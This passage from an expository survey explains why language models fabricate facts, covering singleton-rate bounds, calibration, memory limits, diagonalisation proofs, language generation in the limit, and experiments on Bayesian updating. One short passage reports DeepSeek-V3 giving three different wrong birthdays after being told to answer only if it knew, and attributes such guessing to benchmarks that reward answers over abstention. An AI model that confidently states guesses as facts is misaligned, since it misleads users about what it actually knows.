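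Capitals are arbitrary in this sense, since no rule makes Canberra the capital of Australia. But nearly all of them appear many times in training data, so the singleton rate is close to zero, and so is the lower bound on the error rate. Rarity therefore gives no reason to expect errors about capitals, although a lower bound near zero doesn't rule out a high error rate. In practice, models seldom get capitals wrong.

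Invented citations are harder for the theory to explain. Authors and publishers want their work noticed, so even an obscure article tends to appear on a CV, a departmental web page and several indexes. The singleton rate for citations should therefore be low, yet invented citations became one of the most notorious kinds of fabrication. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models lacked the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. A plain database built from the same training text would have been more reliable, which indicates that the information was in the data but the network did not retain it.

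Kalai and colleagues treat this as an example of a poor model, meaning one that can't represent the pattern or hasn't fitted it well. Letter counting is another example. In ten trials in May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

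Theorem 4 covers errors of this type when each question has exactly one valid answer and abstaining is not allowed. If every question has *C* options, then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}$$

where opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can achieve on the validity test, using any threshold. Consider a trigram model, which sees only the last two words, completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model can't distinguish them. Its misclassification rate is at least one half, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least one half as well. More training data would not help. The bound has no calibration term, so miscalibration offers no way out either.

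### Testing the assumptions

Some of the simplifications make the result more convincing because they leave out mistakes in training text and misleading questions from users, both of which should add errors. Others could make the bound too high. Kalai and Vempala concede that documents with several facts might make fabrication less common, and that facts overlap, as when a post about Alexa Wilkins's lunch at Salumeria also establishes that she has been there.

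Singletons are also harder to count in practice than in theory. Good–Turing assumes independent draws, but one press release can produce fifty news stories. Counting all fifty makes the release's facts look well established. Developers usually remove duplicates, which can turn those facts into singletons. Neither count is clearly right for estimating what the corpus lacks.

Regularity is the most important assumption and the most doubtful. Some people eat the same lunch every day, so a model could guess tomorrow's correctly. Kalai and Vempala therefore allow one unseen statement to be up to *r* times as likely to be true as the average one, and make a similar allowance for frequencies. This multiplies the bound's term for the ratio of facts to falsehoods by *r*. For lunches, that ratio is tiny, so a moderate *r* barely weakens the bound. But they acknowledge that *r* becomes too large if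 many people are predictable, and the bound then gives no information.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that regularity limits discovery. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and almost all are false, a learning algorithm can make discoveries only by extraordinary luck. Equal likelihood is a reasonable assumption for strangers' birthdays but a poor one for chemistry, where known compounds make some untested formulas much more plausible than others.

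They replace the assumption with a "frontier" of unseen statements, each of which has a probability between α and β of being true given the data. All other unseen statements remain almost certainly false. Among the model's statements on the frontier, the expected ratio of discoveries to fabrications must then lie between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every frontier statement has an even chance of being true, the model makes one discovery per fabrication on average.

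Suppose 20% of a model's statements are absent from its data, and half of those are frontier candidates with a 40% chance of being true. Then about 4% of its statements are discoveries and 16% are fabrications. Under strict regularity, the figures would be roughly 0% and 20%. The singleton rate still predicts how much of the model's output goes beyond its data, but it no longer predicts how much of that output is false. Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained models on materials and genomics data with different singleton rates, and found that more singletons led to more discoveries.

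Experiments largely support the predicted relationship for arbitrary facts, where regularity is most plausible. A later section covers these experiments, including *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), which miscalibrates models to reduce fabrication.

### Does giving up calibration help?

Both lower bounds subtract miscalibration, which suggests that a developer could make a model more truthful by making it less calibrated. Das and Srivastava show that this works only if the miscalibration takes a particular form. They define a model's innovation rate as the share of its output that does not appear in its training data. Unlike the missing mass, this rate depends only on the model and its training data, so a developer can measure it by generating text and checking it against that data.

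Suppose that there are at most *K* true statements and |*U*| unseen ones, and that all the unseen ones are equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε,

$$\text{fabrication rate} \;\ge\; \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{\varepsilon\,|U|}\right)$$

The formula has no calibration term. With a million truths, a trillion unseen statements and an innovation rate of 5%, it gives a fabrication rate of at least 4.9995% with 99% probability.

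A second bound holds with even higher probability, at least 1 − *K*/|*U*|, but guarantees a fabrication rate of only the innovation rate divided by *K* + 1. Its proof considers two strategies. If a model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, some of it must fall on false ones, because at most *K* of the statements can be true. If the model concentrates on one statement, it has no way of choosing a true one. In the example, this bound fails at most once in a million cases, but it guarantees a fabrication rate of only about 0.000005%. The bound is therefore useful for proving that some fabrication is almost certain, but not for predicting how much.

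Without the assumption that unseen statements have equal expected frequencies, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training set grows and eventually becomes vacuous, so it doesn't rule out that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava's bounds close this gap because they don't depend on the size of the training set. More data may lower the innovation rate, but almost all of the innovation that remains is still false.

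The result follows almost directly from the assumption. If almost everything outside the data is false and nothing indicates which parts are true, then a model that makes statements outside the data will nearly always be wrong. Das and Srivastava also tried relaxing the assumption, using simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The two researchers and four language models judged whether each new output could be a review, and the share that failed closely followed the innovation rate. But that test measures whether a text is recognisable as a review, not whether it is true, and such simple models produce a lot of gibberish. Exact matching would greatly overstate fabrication by a modern model, which can state a known fact in new words or derive a correct sum. Das and Srivastava suggest counting only outputs that are far in meaning from everything in the corpus.

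In their framework, if a system can retrieve documents, those documents join its training data as statements it has "seen". The system will still fabricate if it goes beyond this larger collection. They add that feedback on whether outputs are true could reduce fabrication without stopping innovation, because it supplies information the theory assumes the system lacks.

### Why a truthful model counts as miscalibrated

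Kalai and colleagues conclude that models that have been trained not to fabricate "should be poorly calibrated". This sounds paradoxical because good calibration normally makes a forecaster more trustworthy. But calibration here means that the model's probabilities match the distribution of text, which doesn't ensure that its claims are true.

Consider 1,000 questions about birthdays, asked as often as they occur in the source. The source always gives the correct date, and the training data contain 800 of the answers. Three systems answer those 800 correctly, but each treats the other 200 differently.

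| System | Response to the 200 missing birthdays | False dates | δ | Factually calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | Draws a date at random, with probability 1/365 each | about 199 | 0 | Yes |
| Guesser | Picks one date per person and gives it with probability 1 | about 199 | about 0.2 | No |
| Abstainer | Says "I don't know" | 0 | 0.2 | Yes |

By the theorems' definition, the abstainer is miscalibrated because its answers depart from the distribution of text. It answers "I don't know" about a birthday a fifth of the time, and that answer never appears in the source. Its confidence about the facts can still be perfectly calibrated. It is correctly certain of 800 dates, and for each of the other 200 people it could internally assign a probability of 1/365 to every possible date. No theorem in this section rules out a model that is both truthful and calibrated about facts.

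The guesser has almost the same δ as the abstainer and fabricates as often as the imitator. Miscalibration with respect to text is therefore necessary for a low fabrication rate on rare facts, but not sufficient. This agrees with Das and Srivastava's result, since the guesser still makes statements outside its data. The abstainer does not, because it asserts nothing about the birthday, and Kalai and Vempala's model treats the empty statement as already in the data.

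The imitator is also factually calibrated, like the model in the earlier example of a stranger's birthday. The proofs therefore give a reason not to believe statements sampled from a text predictor, but they don't show that its probabilities are wrong.

Log loss explains why a base model ends up like the imitator. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for a missing birthday, its loss is 5.90. If it instead gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 over the dates, its loss rises to 10.5, because the source states a date. Training on such text therefore always penalises the honest answer.

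The theorems rule out a model that matches the distribution of text, covers facts its data lack and never states a falsehood. Some commentators have taken them to mean that language models will always fabricate, a reading Kalai and Vempala explicitly rejected, despite their paper's title. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never fabricates because it uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI likewise wrote in its summary that models "can abstain when uncertain", and Vempala sees no reason in principle why post-training could not reduce fabrication to zero.

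A model that can abstain may still guess. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that such guessing persists after post-training partly because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know".

To abstain at the right times, a model also has to recognise which facts it lacks. This is trivial for a database, because a search either finds an entry or doesn't. A neural network has no list of its contents to search, but it may still be able to learn which facts it lacks. According to OpenAI's summary, this can be easier than knowing the answers. In its example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge how confident to be in its answer.

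## Proofs from limited memory, computability and positive-only data

Three further arguments that fabrication is unavoidable don't need the calibration condition behind the singleton bound. The first is that storing an exact list of known facts, as a database does, takes memory, and a network without enough memory for this will misclassify some claims it has never seen as facts it has learned. The second is based on the limits of computation. The third is that training text contains examples of what is valid but doesn't mark what is invalid.

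### Too little memory for every fact

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) make abstention as easy as possible. Every fact appears in training and every other claim counts as false, so a system that remembered its training data exactly would never err. The facts are chosen at random from the plausible claims. The system receives a claim and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the claim is to be a fact.

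Suppose that three of 1,000 possible telephone extensions are in use. There are about 166 million ways to choose three, so recording the exact set takes about 27 bits. A system with only six bits can instead store the number of a rule that accepts all three. Before it learns the three extensions, it fixes a numbered series of random rules, each of which accepts any given extension with probability 1/4. A rule accepts all three with probability 1/64, so on average the 64th rule is the first that works, and its number takes about six bits. The system then accepts every extension in use, but also about 249 of the other 997.

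Computer scientists call this a lossy membership filter. Rules that accept one extension in eight would need nine bits and wrongly accept about 125, so each extra bit per fact halves the false acceptances. The system can't instead remember one extension and reject the rest, because recording one takes ten bits. With a million possible extensions, recording one would take 20 bits, while the filter that accepts a quarter of them would still need six. Certainty therefore needs more memory as the number of plausible falsehoods grows, but keeping the rate of false acceptance fixed does not.

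Guo and Li's theorem generalises this to any scores, in the limit where facts are a vanishing share of plausible claims. The memory needed per fact, in bits, is at least

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N)$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of scores on facts, $\mu_K$, and the distribution on non-facts, $\mu_N$. For a filter that accepts every fact and a share *q* of non-facts, this is $\log_2(1/q)$, or two bits when *q* is 1/4. The proof rests on the observation that scores depend on the facts only through the stored memory, so they can't carry more information about which claims are facts than the memory does. Guo and Li also prove that the minimum is attainable.

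They then ask which scores are best under log loss, averaged separately over facts and non-facts. In the only optimum, every fact gets the same score, a share *q* of non-facts also gets that score, and the rest get zero. With two bits per fact and equal weight on the two averages, the shared score is 0.8 and the two average losses total 0.63. A store with the same memory could forget half the facts and cut false acceptances from 25% to 1.6%, but its total loss would be at least 1.02, because log loss punishes low scores on the forgotten facts. The optimal store therefore fabricates instead of forgetting, and no threshold on its scores can separate the fabrications from the facts, because both have exactly the same score.

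But that score depends on the mix of questions. A score of 0.8 is calibrated if half of the questions concern facts. If someone picked claims at random from the 1,000 extensions, only about 1% of the claims the system accepted would be facts, and the best score for them would be about 0.01. Limited memory explains why the system confuses some non-facts with facts, but it is highly confident in them because the mix of questions gives the few facts as much total weight as the many non-facts.

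A system can lower its rate of false acceptance by abstaining on some facts it has learned, as the store that forgets half of them does. But to accept no falsehoods at all, it must either abstain on everything or use memory per fact that grows without limit as the number of plausible claims grows. Achieving a low but nonzero rate takes much less memory. If a filter uses 10 bits for each known birthday and its errors fall at random, it accepts at least one of the 365 possible dates for about 30% of strangers. With 20 bits, that falls to about 0.03%.

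Guo and Li tested the theory by training small Transformers to distinguish 15,145 random 15-letter strings, the "facts", from all other strings. The network with one parameter per fact scored some non-facts as high as the facts, and used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. When the training loss gave facts little weight, the scores spread out more than the theory predicts. Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, used 14–22% more information than the minimum when fine-tuned on 10,000 random ID numbers or real book numbers.

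It is less certain that large models are short of memory for facts. Guo and Li argue that grammar and other regularities reduce training loss more than rare facts do, and so take up capacity first. That would fit Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that models invent citations because they lack capacity. The theorem does not apply to a model that can look facts up in an external store, because its parameters do not have to hold them.

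### A truth chosen to contradict the model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) place no limit on memory or training data. They represent the truth as a function that gives one correct answer to every possible input. They define a model as hallucinating if it gets at least one input wrong at every stage of training. They ask whether any model could learn every such function that a computer can compute.

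Their negative answer uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor devised to compare infinite sets. One lists the models and the questions, then chooses the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
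| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

The list can be infinite and include every model at every stage of its training, provided that a program can generate it. A small change to the proof makes each model wrong infinitely often. If answers can be any text, one can choose the correct answer to question 100 to differ from each of the first 100 models' answers, and do the same for every other question number. Model 1 is then wrong about every question, and model 50 is wrong about question 50 and every later one.

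This shows that no model is right under every possible truth. Xu and colleagues infer that real models can't avoid hallucination either, since their formal world is part of the real one. That inference is weak because the proof builds the truth out of the models' own answers, and we have no reason to think the facts of geography or medicine are arranged to contradict a particular model. The argument is more concrete for tasks that need too much computation. Listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least $2^n$ steps, so any model whose running time grows only polynomially must fail when *n* is large. But failing to complete a long task has little to do with claiming to know someone's birthday.

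Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't apply to a model that never answers, since it can't hallucinate. But if a model answers any question outside its training data, they can choose a ground truth that makes the answer wrong. They add that their theorem doesn't apply to models with access to external knowledge, which gives them information about the ground truth beyond the training examples.

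*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends diagonalisation to models that assign probabilities to many answers. It illustrates the limit with a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. Any sentence the model produces fails the request, and the paper counts a refusal as a failure too. But a refusal asserts nothing false, so this example doesn't show that a model must fabricate.

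### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single truth about which every computable model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. They object that the number of such inputs is a poor guide to how often a model errs. Suppose that users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that gets the first 20 questions right and all the others wrong makes infinitely many errors, but fewer than one in a million of the users' questions gets a wrong answer.

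They then prove that, for any truth and any fixed distribution of questions, enough correct training examples can make the probability of error as small as one likes. The proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer in its data and returns an empty reply to any other question. Its error rate is at most the missing mass, which shrinks towards zero as the data grow. Suzuki and colleagues count the empty reply as an error unless it happens to be an acceptable answer. If the empty reply counts as an abstention instead, the program never fabricates, however little data it has.

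This guarantee needs an enormous amount of data, because the training examples must include nearly every input that users are likely to type. With 27 characters, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible inputs of length 20. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better without assumptions about language. If the training examples number at most half of the possible inputs, then for any algorithm there is some truth for which its expected error rate is at least one half.

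Suzuki and colleagues' result counters the claim that diagonalisation makes errors a practical problem, but it doesn't imply that real models will make few errors. They conclude that where hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm. The explanation then depends on factors such as how often a fact appears in training and how much a model can store.

### Valid sentences from an unknown language

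Training text consists mostly of things people wrote and rarely includes a list of things that would have been wrong to write. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies what a learner can do with valid examples alone. A "language" here is any infinite set of valid strings, such as grammatical sentences or true statements. An adversary secretly chooses one language from a known list, which may be infinite, and reveals its strings one at a time, eventually showing all of them. After each example, the algorithm must produce a new string, and it gets no feedback on whether that string is valid. It succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all of its outputs are valid.

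E. Mark Gold introduced an older version of this game in 1967, in which the learner has to name the language instead. This is often impossible. Suppose the strings are integers, and each candidate language consists of evenly spaced integers that continue forever either upwards only or in both directions. After the adversary has shown every integer from −5 to 20, the language could be all integers or only those from −5 up. If the learner guesses "from −5 up", the adversary shows −6. If it guesses "all integers", the adversary can keep showing only larger numbers until the learner changes its guess, so no strategy settles on the right answer in every case.

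Generating is easy in this example. A learner that has seen 3 and 7 can safely produce 11, 15, 19 and so on, because every candidate that contains 3 and 7 also contains those numbers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable list of languages, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Using the first candidate on the list until an example contradicts it, then moving to the next, can fail because no example will ever contradict a candidate that contains the whole true language and more. The successful algorithm looks for candidates that fit all the examples so far and lie inside every earlier candidate that fits. These candidates form a chain, each inside the one before. The examples eventually rule out every earlier candidate that doesn't contain the true language, so the true language eventually joins the chain permanently. At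 each step, the algorithm considers a longer stretch of the list and generates from the candidate furthest along the chain. From some point on, that candidate is the true language or a part of it, so every output is valid.

The algorithm can never determine when it has reached that point. Suppose each language is an increasing sequence of evenly spaced integers plus any finite number of stray integers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a strategy for this case, which is to take the two largest numbers seen and continue their spacing. After 11 and 20, for example, the learner produces 29. This is always right once the adversary has shown all the stray numbers and moved far enough up the sequence. But for any number the learner hasn't seen, some possible language contains all the examples and excludes that number. A learner that produced a new number only when its examples guaranteed it was valid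 would therefore never produce one. Learning from valid examples can thus make a system permanently reliable without ever giving it grounds for certainty.

### Validity and breadth

Moving along the chain can leave the algorithm with an ever narrower part of the true language. Its outputs are valid, but there may be many valid strings it can no longer produce. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a generator could be valid and also have breadth, meaning it could produce every valid string it hasn't already seen. Log loss pushes text predictors towards breadth because it is infinite on any text to which a model gives zero probability.

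Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that the two are incompatible for any list of languages that a learner can't identify. Their theorem covers every generator that writes one token at a time, including current language models. A program can determine whether such a generator could ever produce a given string. If the generator's possible outputs eventually matched the true language exactly, a learner could compare them with each candidate language on a growing set of strings and choose the earliest candidate that agreed. Every wrong candidate listed before the true language differs from it on some string, so the learner would eventually rule it out. The learner would then identify the true language, which is impossible for such a list. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, extended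 the result to other types of generator.

Invalid examples remove the obstacle. For the integers from −5 to 20, learning that −6 is invalid would immediately rule out "all integers". A learner that sees both valid and invalid strings with correct labels can identify the language from any countable list of languages, and can then generate with both validity and breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as a theoretical reason to expect post-training feedback to reduce fabrication.

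The impossibility theorem gives no error rate, since a generator violates validity if it has any chance of producing an invalid string, even one in a trillion. Full breadth is also a demanding standard, and a valid generator can fall short of it and still produce much of the true language. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) report in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that a later algorithm makes only finitely many errors on any countable list while producing at least half of the true language, measured as a share of its strings in a fixed order. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the adversary's own examples may use up the rest.

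### How often a generator must err

Panigrahi and colleagues also study generators that never stop making errors, and classify collections of languages by the lowest long-run error rate that an algorithm can guarantee. For every rate above 0% and up to 100%, they construct a collection for which that rate is the lowest possible. For other collections, an algorithm cannot avoid making infinitely many errors, but their share of all outputs can fall to zero.

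One such collection uses an endlessly branching tree that starts from a single point at level 1. Each point at level n holds n strings, and a language consists of all the strings along one endless path. When the adversary reveals one string at a point, the algorithm can safely produce any of the others there. Once the adversary has revealed them all, the algorithm must guess which of two branches the path takes, and the adversary takes the other. This forces one error per level, or 100 errors in the first 5,050 steps (2%) and 1,000 in the first 500,500 (0.2%). To force a higher long-run rate, Panigrahi and colleagues change how many strings at each level are safe.

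In the extreme case, the language can be any infinite set of positive integers. The adversary then always reveals a number larger than every number either side has used, so the algorithm never produces a valid output.

These rates don't estimate how often a language model must fabricate. They apply only to uncountable collections of languages, whose members can't all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The languages that computer programs can define form a countable collection, for which an algorithm need make only finitely many errors. The game also requires an output at every step. In the tree example, an algorithm that could output nothing when it had no safe strings left would never err.

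The table compares the assumptions behind the four impossibility results.

| Proof | What it assumes | Rate or existence | Does abstention escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited memory | Arbitrary facts, rare among plausible claims, and too little memory for an exact list | Rate: with *b* bits per fact and every fact accepted, at least a share 2⁻ᵇ of non-facts in the limit | Partly; refusing more facts lowers the rate, but reaching zero means refusing everything |
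| Diagonalisation | The truth can be any computable function, including one built to contradict the model | Existence: infinitely many errors, possibly with negligible probability | Yes, if the model declines every question outside its training data |
| Validity and breadth | Valid examples only, a language that the learner can't identify, and a generator that must cover all of it | Existence: some chance of an invalid output, however small | Yes, because leaving valid strings unsaid gives up breadth |
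| Hierarchy of error rates | Valid examples only, an uncountable collection, a worst-case adversary and an output at every step | Rate: from 0% to 100%, depending on the collection | Yes, but the game forbids it |

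## Experiments on whether models update like Bayesians

The impossibility proofs concern idealised learners, but some of the theory can be tested on real models. Coin tosses are a convenient starting point because the ideal Bayesian forecast is easy to calculate. To test how a model learns from evidence in its prompt, researchers include a series of tosses there and compare the model's predictions with that forecast.

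### Drift in imagined data

Falck and colleagues ran the first major test in 2024. It used the martingale property, which says that a Bayesian's forecast stays the same, on average, after updating on observations sampled from that forecast. They showed each model 50 tosses of a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, then repeatedly had it generate 25 or 100 more.

Suppose 15 of the 50 tosses are heads. A Bayesian who started with every chance of heads equally likely gives the next toss a 16/52 chance of heads, or about 31%. Across many generated sequences, the share of heads should be about 31% at every position from the 51st toss onward. One test statistic measures the average change in this share between earlier and later positions. Another tests whether a generated head raises the chance of heads equally for the next toss and for much later ones. Falck and colleagues compared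 both statistics with the 95% range for a simulated Bayesian. After 50 tosses, the choice of prior hardly affects this range, so a model whose statistics fall well outside it is probably unlike any reasonable Bayesian.

With 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range, although GPT-4 left it for two of the three coins. With 100 tosses, departures were more common. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3 clearly drifted, but GPT-3.5 did not. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both drifted on short text records of whether patients had a symptom and a disease.

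This drift is the "introspective hallucination" described earlier. It differs from fabrication because it can happen without the model stating anything false.

Long sequences are a severe test, because a model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of going wrong within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues therefore kept the sequences fairly short and made the checks robust to outliers. They also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about the coin shrank as the prompt included more tosses. It shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

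Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, takes these results to suggest that instruction tuning makes models less coherent. GPT-3 did best in the coin tests, followed by GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. But GPT-3.5 did best on the bell curve, and these models differ in more than their tuning, so the evidence is weak.

### What order sensitivity costs

If a model violates the martingale property on data whose order is irrelevant, its predictions must depend on that order. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction, but argue that the practical question is how much this harms prediction. Log loss doesn't penalise a model for predictions it would have made if the same data had arrived in another order.

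Let $L_n$ be a predictor's total log loss on *n* observations. This is also called code length, because it is the number of bits needed to record the observations using the predictor's probabilities. If the data come from a Bayesian reference process *B*, with next-step predictions $b_t$, and the model *Q* predicts $q_t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_B\bigl[L_n(Q) - L_n(B)\bigr] = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_B\,\mathrm{KL}(b_t \,\|\, q_t)$$

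The model's expected excess code length equals its cumulative Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Bayesian predictions. Order sensitivity increases the loss only by making the model's predictions worse.

After 256 observations of coin-like data, the excess was 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion version. With four possible symbols instead of two, the figures were 0.039 and 0.022. These excesses are small, but as in the argument from log loss to calibration, they can come from moderate errors in probability. For a fair coin, giving heads a probability of 42% instead of 50% adds 0.020 bits, and giving it 44% adds 0.011.

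Chlon and colleagues also separate out the error that comes from relying on a single ordering. Suppose the right forecast is 50%, and a model says 40% when the tosses are in one order and 60% when they are in another. Its average forecast is right, but each forecast diverges from the right one by 0.029 bits. In this sense, a model can be Bayesian "in expectation" but not in any particular run. When the researchers averaged the Qwen models' predictions over orderings, the divergence after 256 observations was only about 0.002 bits for the smaller model and 0.001 for the larger.

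After 256 tosses, a forecaster who reports the observed share of heads does almost as well as a Bayesian, so these figures don't establish that the models are Bayesian. The two methods differ more after a few tosses. If the first four are all heads, the simple forecaster gives tails a probability of zero, while a Bayesian still gives it some chance. With four observations, the smaller Qwen model's order-averaged predictions were 0.13 bits closer to the Bayesian's than to the simple forecaster's. By 256 the difference had vanished, so the small samples provide better evidence.

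Chlon and colleagues don't claim in their reply that models contain literal posterior distributions or that all order effects are harmless. They acknowledge that the 0.020 and 0.011 figures come from adjusted predictions, which mix 1% of a uniform distribution into the model's own to rule out extreme losses. They also concede that averaging over orderings makes sense only when order doesn't matter, which isn't true of a story or a chronology.

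The extra log loss from sensitivity to the order of evidence also varies by task. On a set of factual questions with several pieces of evidence, averaging over their order reduced log loss per token (in natural logarithms) by 0.104 for Qwen2.5 7B but by only 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The reply and the original test are compatible because they measure different things. Real tosses can correct a model's earlier errors as it predicts, but when the model generates the tosses itself, its errors become part of the data for later predictions. Small errors can also accumulate. An excess loss of 0.011 bits per toss comes to 1.1 bits over 100 tosses, so a typical sequence is about twice as probable under the Bayesian predictor as under the model. Good next-step predictions therefore don't guarantee that a model's simulated patients or survey respondents will be reliable.

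### Starting points and updates

A forecast can be wrong because of the prior or because of the update. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) examined these separately in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They first gave models prompts that included no previous tosses, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. Base models generally gave heads a probability of 60–80%, even when the prompt stated a different percentage for the coin.

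Favouring heads may be a reasonable prediction of text. Some models' vocabularies have no single token for "tails", which suggests that the word is less common in writing than "heads". As with the kettle reviews, if people write about heads more often than tails, a good text predictor should favour heads even though real coins don't.

Adding tosses to the prompt moved the models' predictions towards the coin's true rate. Three tosses helped considerably, but some error remained even after 100. Larger Pythia models were no better at this. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most deviations from Bayesian forecasts came from poor priors rather than faulty updates.

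They also changed the coin's bias from 75% heads in the first 50 tosses to 25% in the next 50. A Bayesian who assumes the bias is fixed adapts slowly, because the early tosses count as much as the recent ones. The models' predictions were closer to those of a forecaster who gradually discounts old tosses. If each new toss reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, for example, a toss from ten steps ago counts about 35% as much as the latest.

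Discounting earlier tosses makes order matter, so it violates exchangeability, but it isn't necessarily irrational. A Bayesian who thought the coin might change would also give recent tosses more weight. A similar assumption might be reasonable for a model trained on ordinary text, where topics and speakers change. Tests that compare models with a Bayesian who assumes a fixed coin can therefore count a different assumption about the source as a failure to update. *Position* (2026), an article about AI agents, similarly warns that martingale and exchangeability tests can be sensitive to prompts and to a mismatch between models.

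Updates on ordinary language look weaker. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested base models with up to about 15 billion parameters. In one example, a speaker who prefers "social observers" is about to name a favourite author. The researchers measured how many times higher the model's probability for that preference is when the speaker's favourite is Jane Austen than when it is Shakespeare. By Bayes's rule, learning the preference should shift the model's odds between the two authors by the same factor.

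Across 6,460 such comparisons per model, the actual and expected shifts correlated at 0.48 to 0.74 for the models in the paper's main table, and larger models generally did better. But the actual shifts were only 30–48% of the expected size on a logarithmic scale, so evidence that should multiply the odds by ten would multiply them by two or three. Imran and colleagues don't know why. Noise could explain part of the shortfall, because the expected shifts come from the probabilities of particular phrases, which also depend on wording. The example also concerns what a speaker will say next, so even a perfect score would show that a model's predictions about speakers are consistent, not that it is accurate about the world.

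### When a model reads its own answers

Kim and colleagues applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions in 2026. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times in one output, so each answer became part of the context for the next. On a commonsense question, the model's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised.

They tried two remedies. First, they put five "seed" answers in the prompt, sampled independently from the model in the ordinary way. Second, they fine-tuned the model so that its early predictions matched its later, more stable ones, without giving it the correct answers. Both reduced drift, and the combination worked best. The table shows the expected calibration error on three sets of questions.

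| Method | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0.246 |
| Repeated answers | 0.127 | 0.162 | 0.176 |
| Repeated answers after five seeds | 0.197 | 0.126 | 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned model with five seeds | 0.067 | 0.085 | 0.157 |

Reducing drift did not always improve calibration. Seed answers made calibration worse on CommonsenseQA, and adding fine-tuning made it worse on TinyMMLU. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable prediction can be badly calibrated, and that their method stabilises a model's answers whether or not they are correct.

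Models also read their own output when they reason step by step. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's initial position predicts how its stated confidence will change. For a Bayesian it should not. If someone at 80% could expect further thought to raise that to 85%, they should already be at 85%. The researchers fitted the line

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + M\, b_{\text{prior}}$$

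where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the confidence before a reasoning step, Δ*b* is the change and *M* is the Martingale Score. With a score of 0.1, the average change is six percentage points higher for claims that start at 80% than for claims that start at 20%. A positive score therefore means that confidence tends to move further in the direction it already leans, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

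The experiments covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three types of system prompt. The tasks were forecasting events, discussing contested opinions from an online forum and deciding whether a conference should accept a paper. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and task had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for opinions and 0.086 for papers. Telling models to think critically made almost no difference overall.

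Another language model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and estimated how confident it sounded. Random errors in these estimates are unlikely to explain the positive scores, because if the judge overestimates the initial confidence by chance, it will tend to underestimate the next change, which lowers the score. A systematic effect of style is more plausible, since an argument may open cautiously and end firmly even if the model's answer was never in doubt. But higher scores went with less accurate forecasts, so style is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers could not show this relationship for the paper decisions.

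### Gathering evidence

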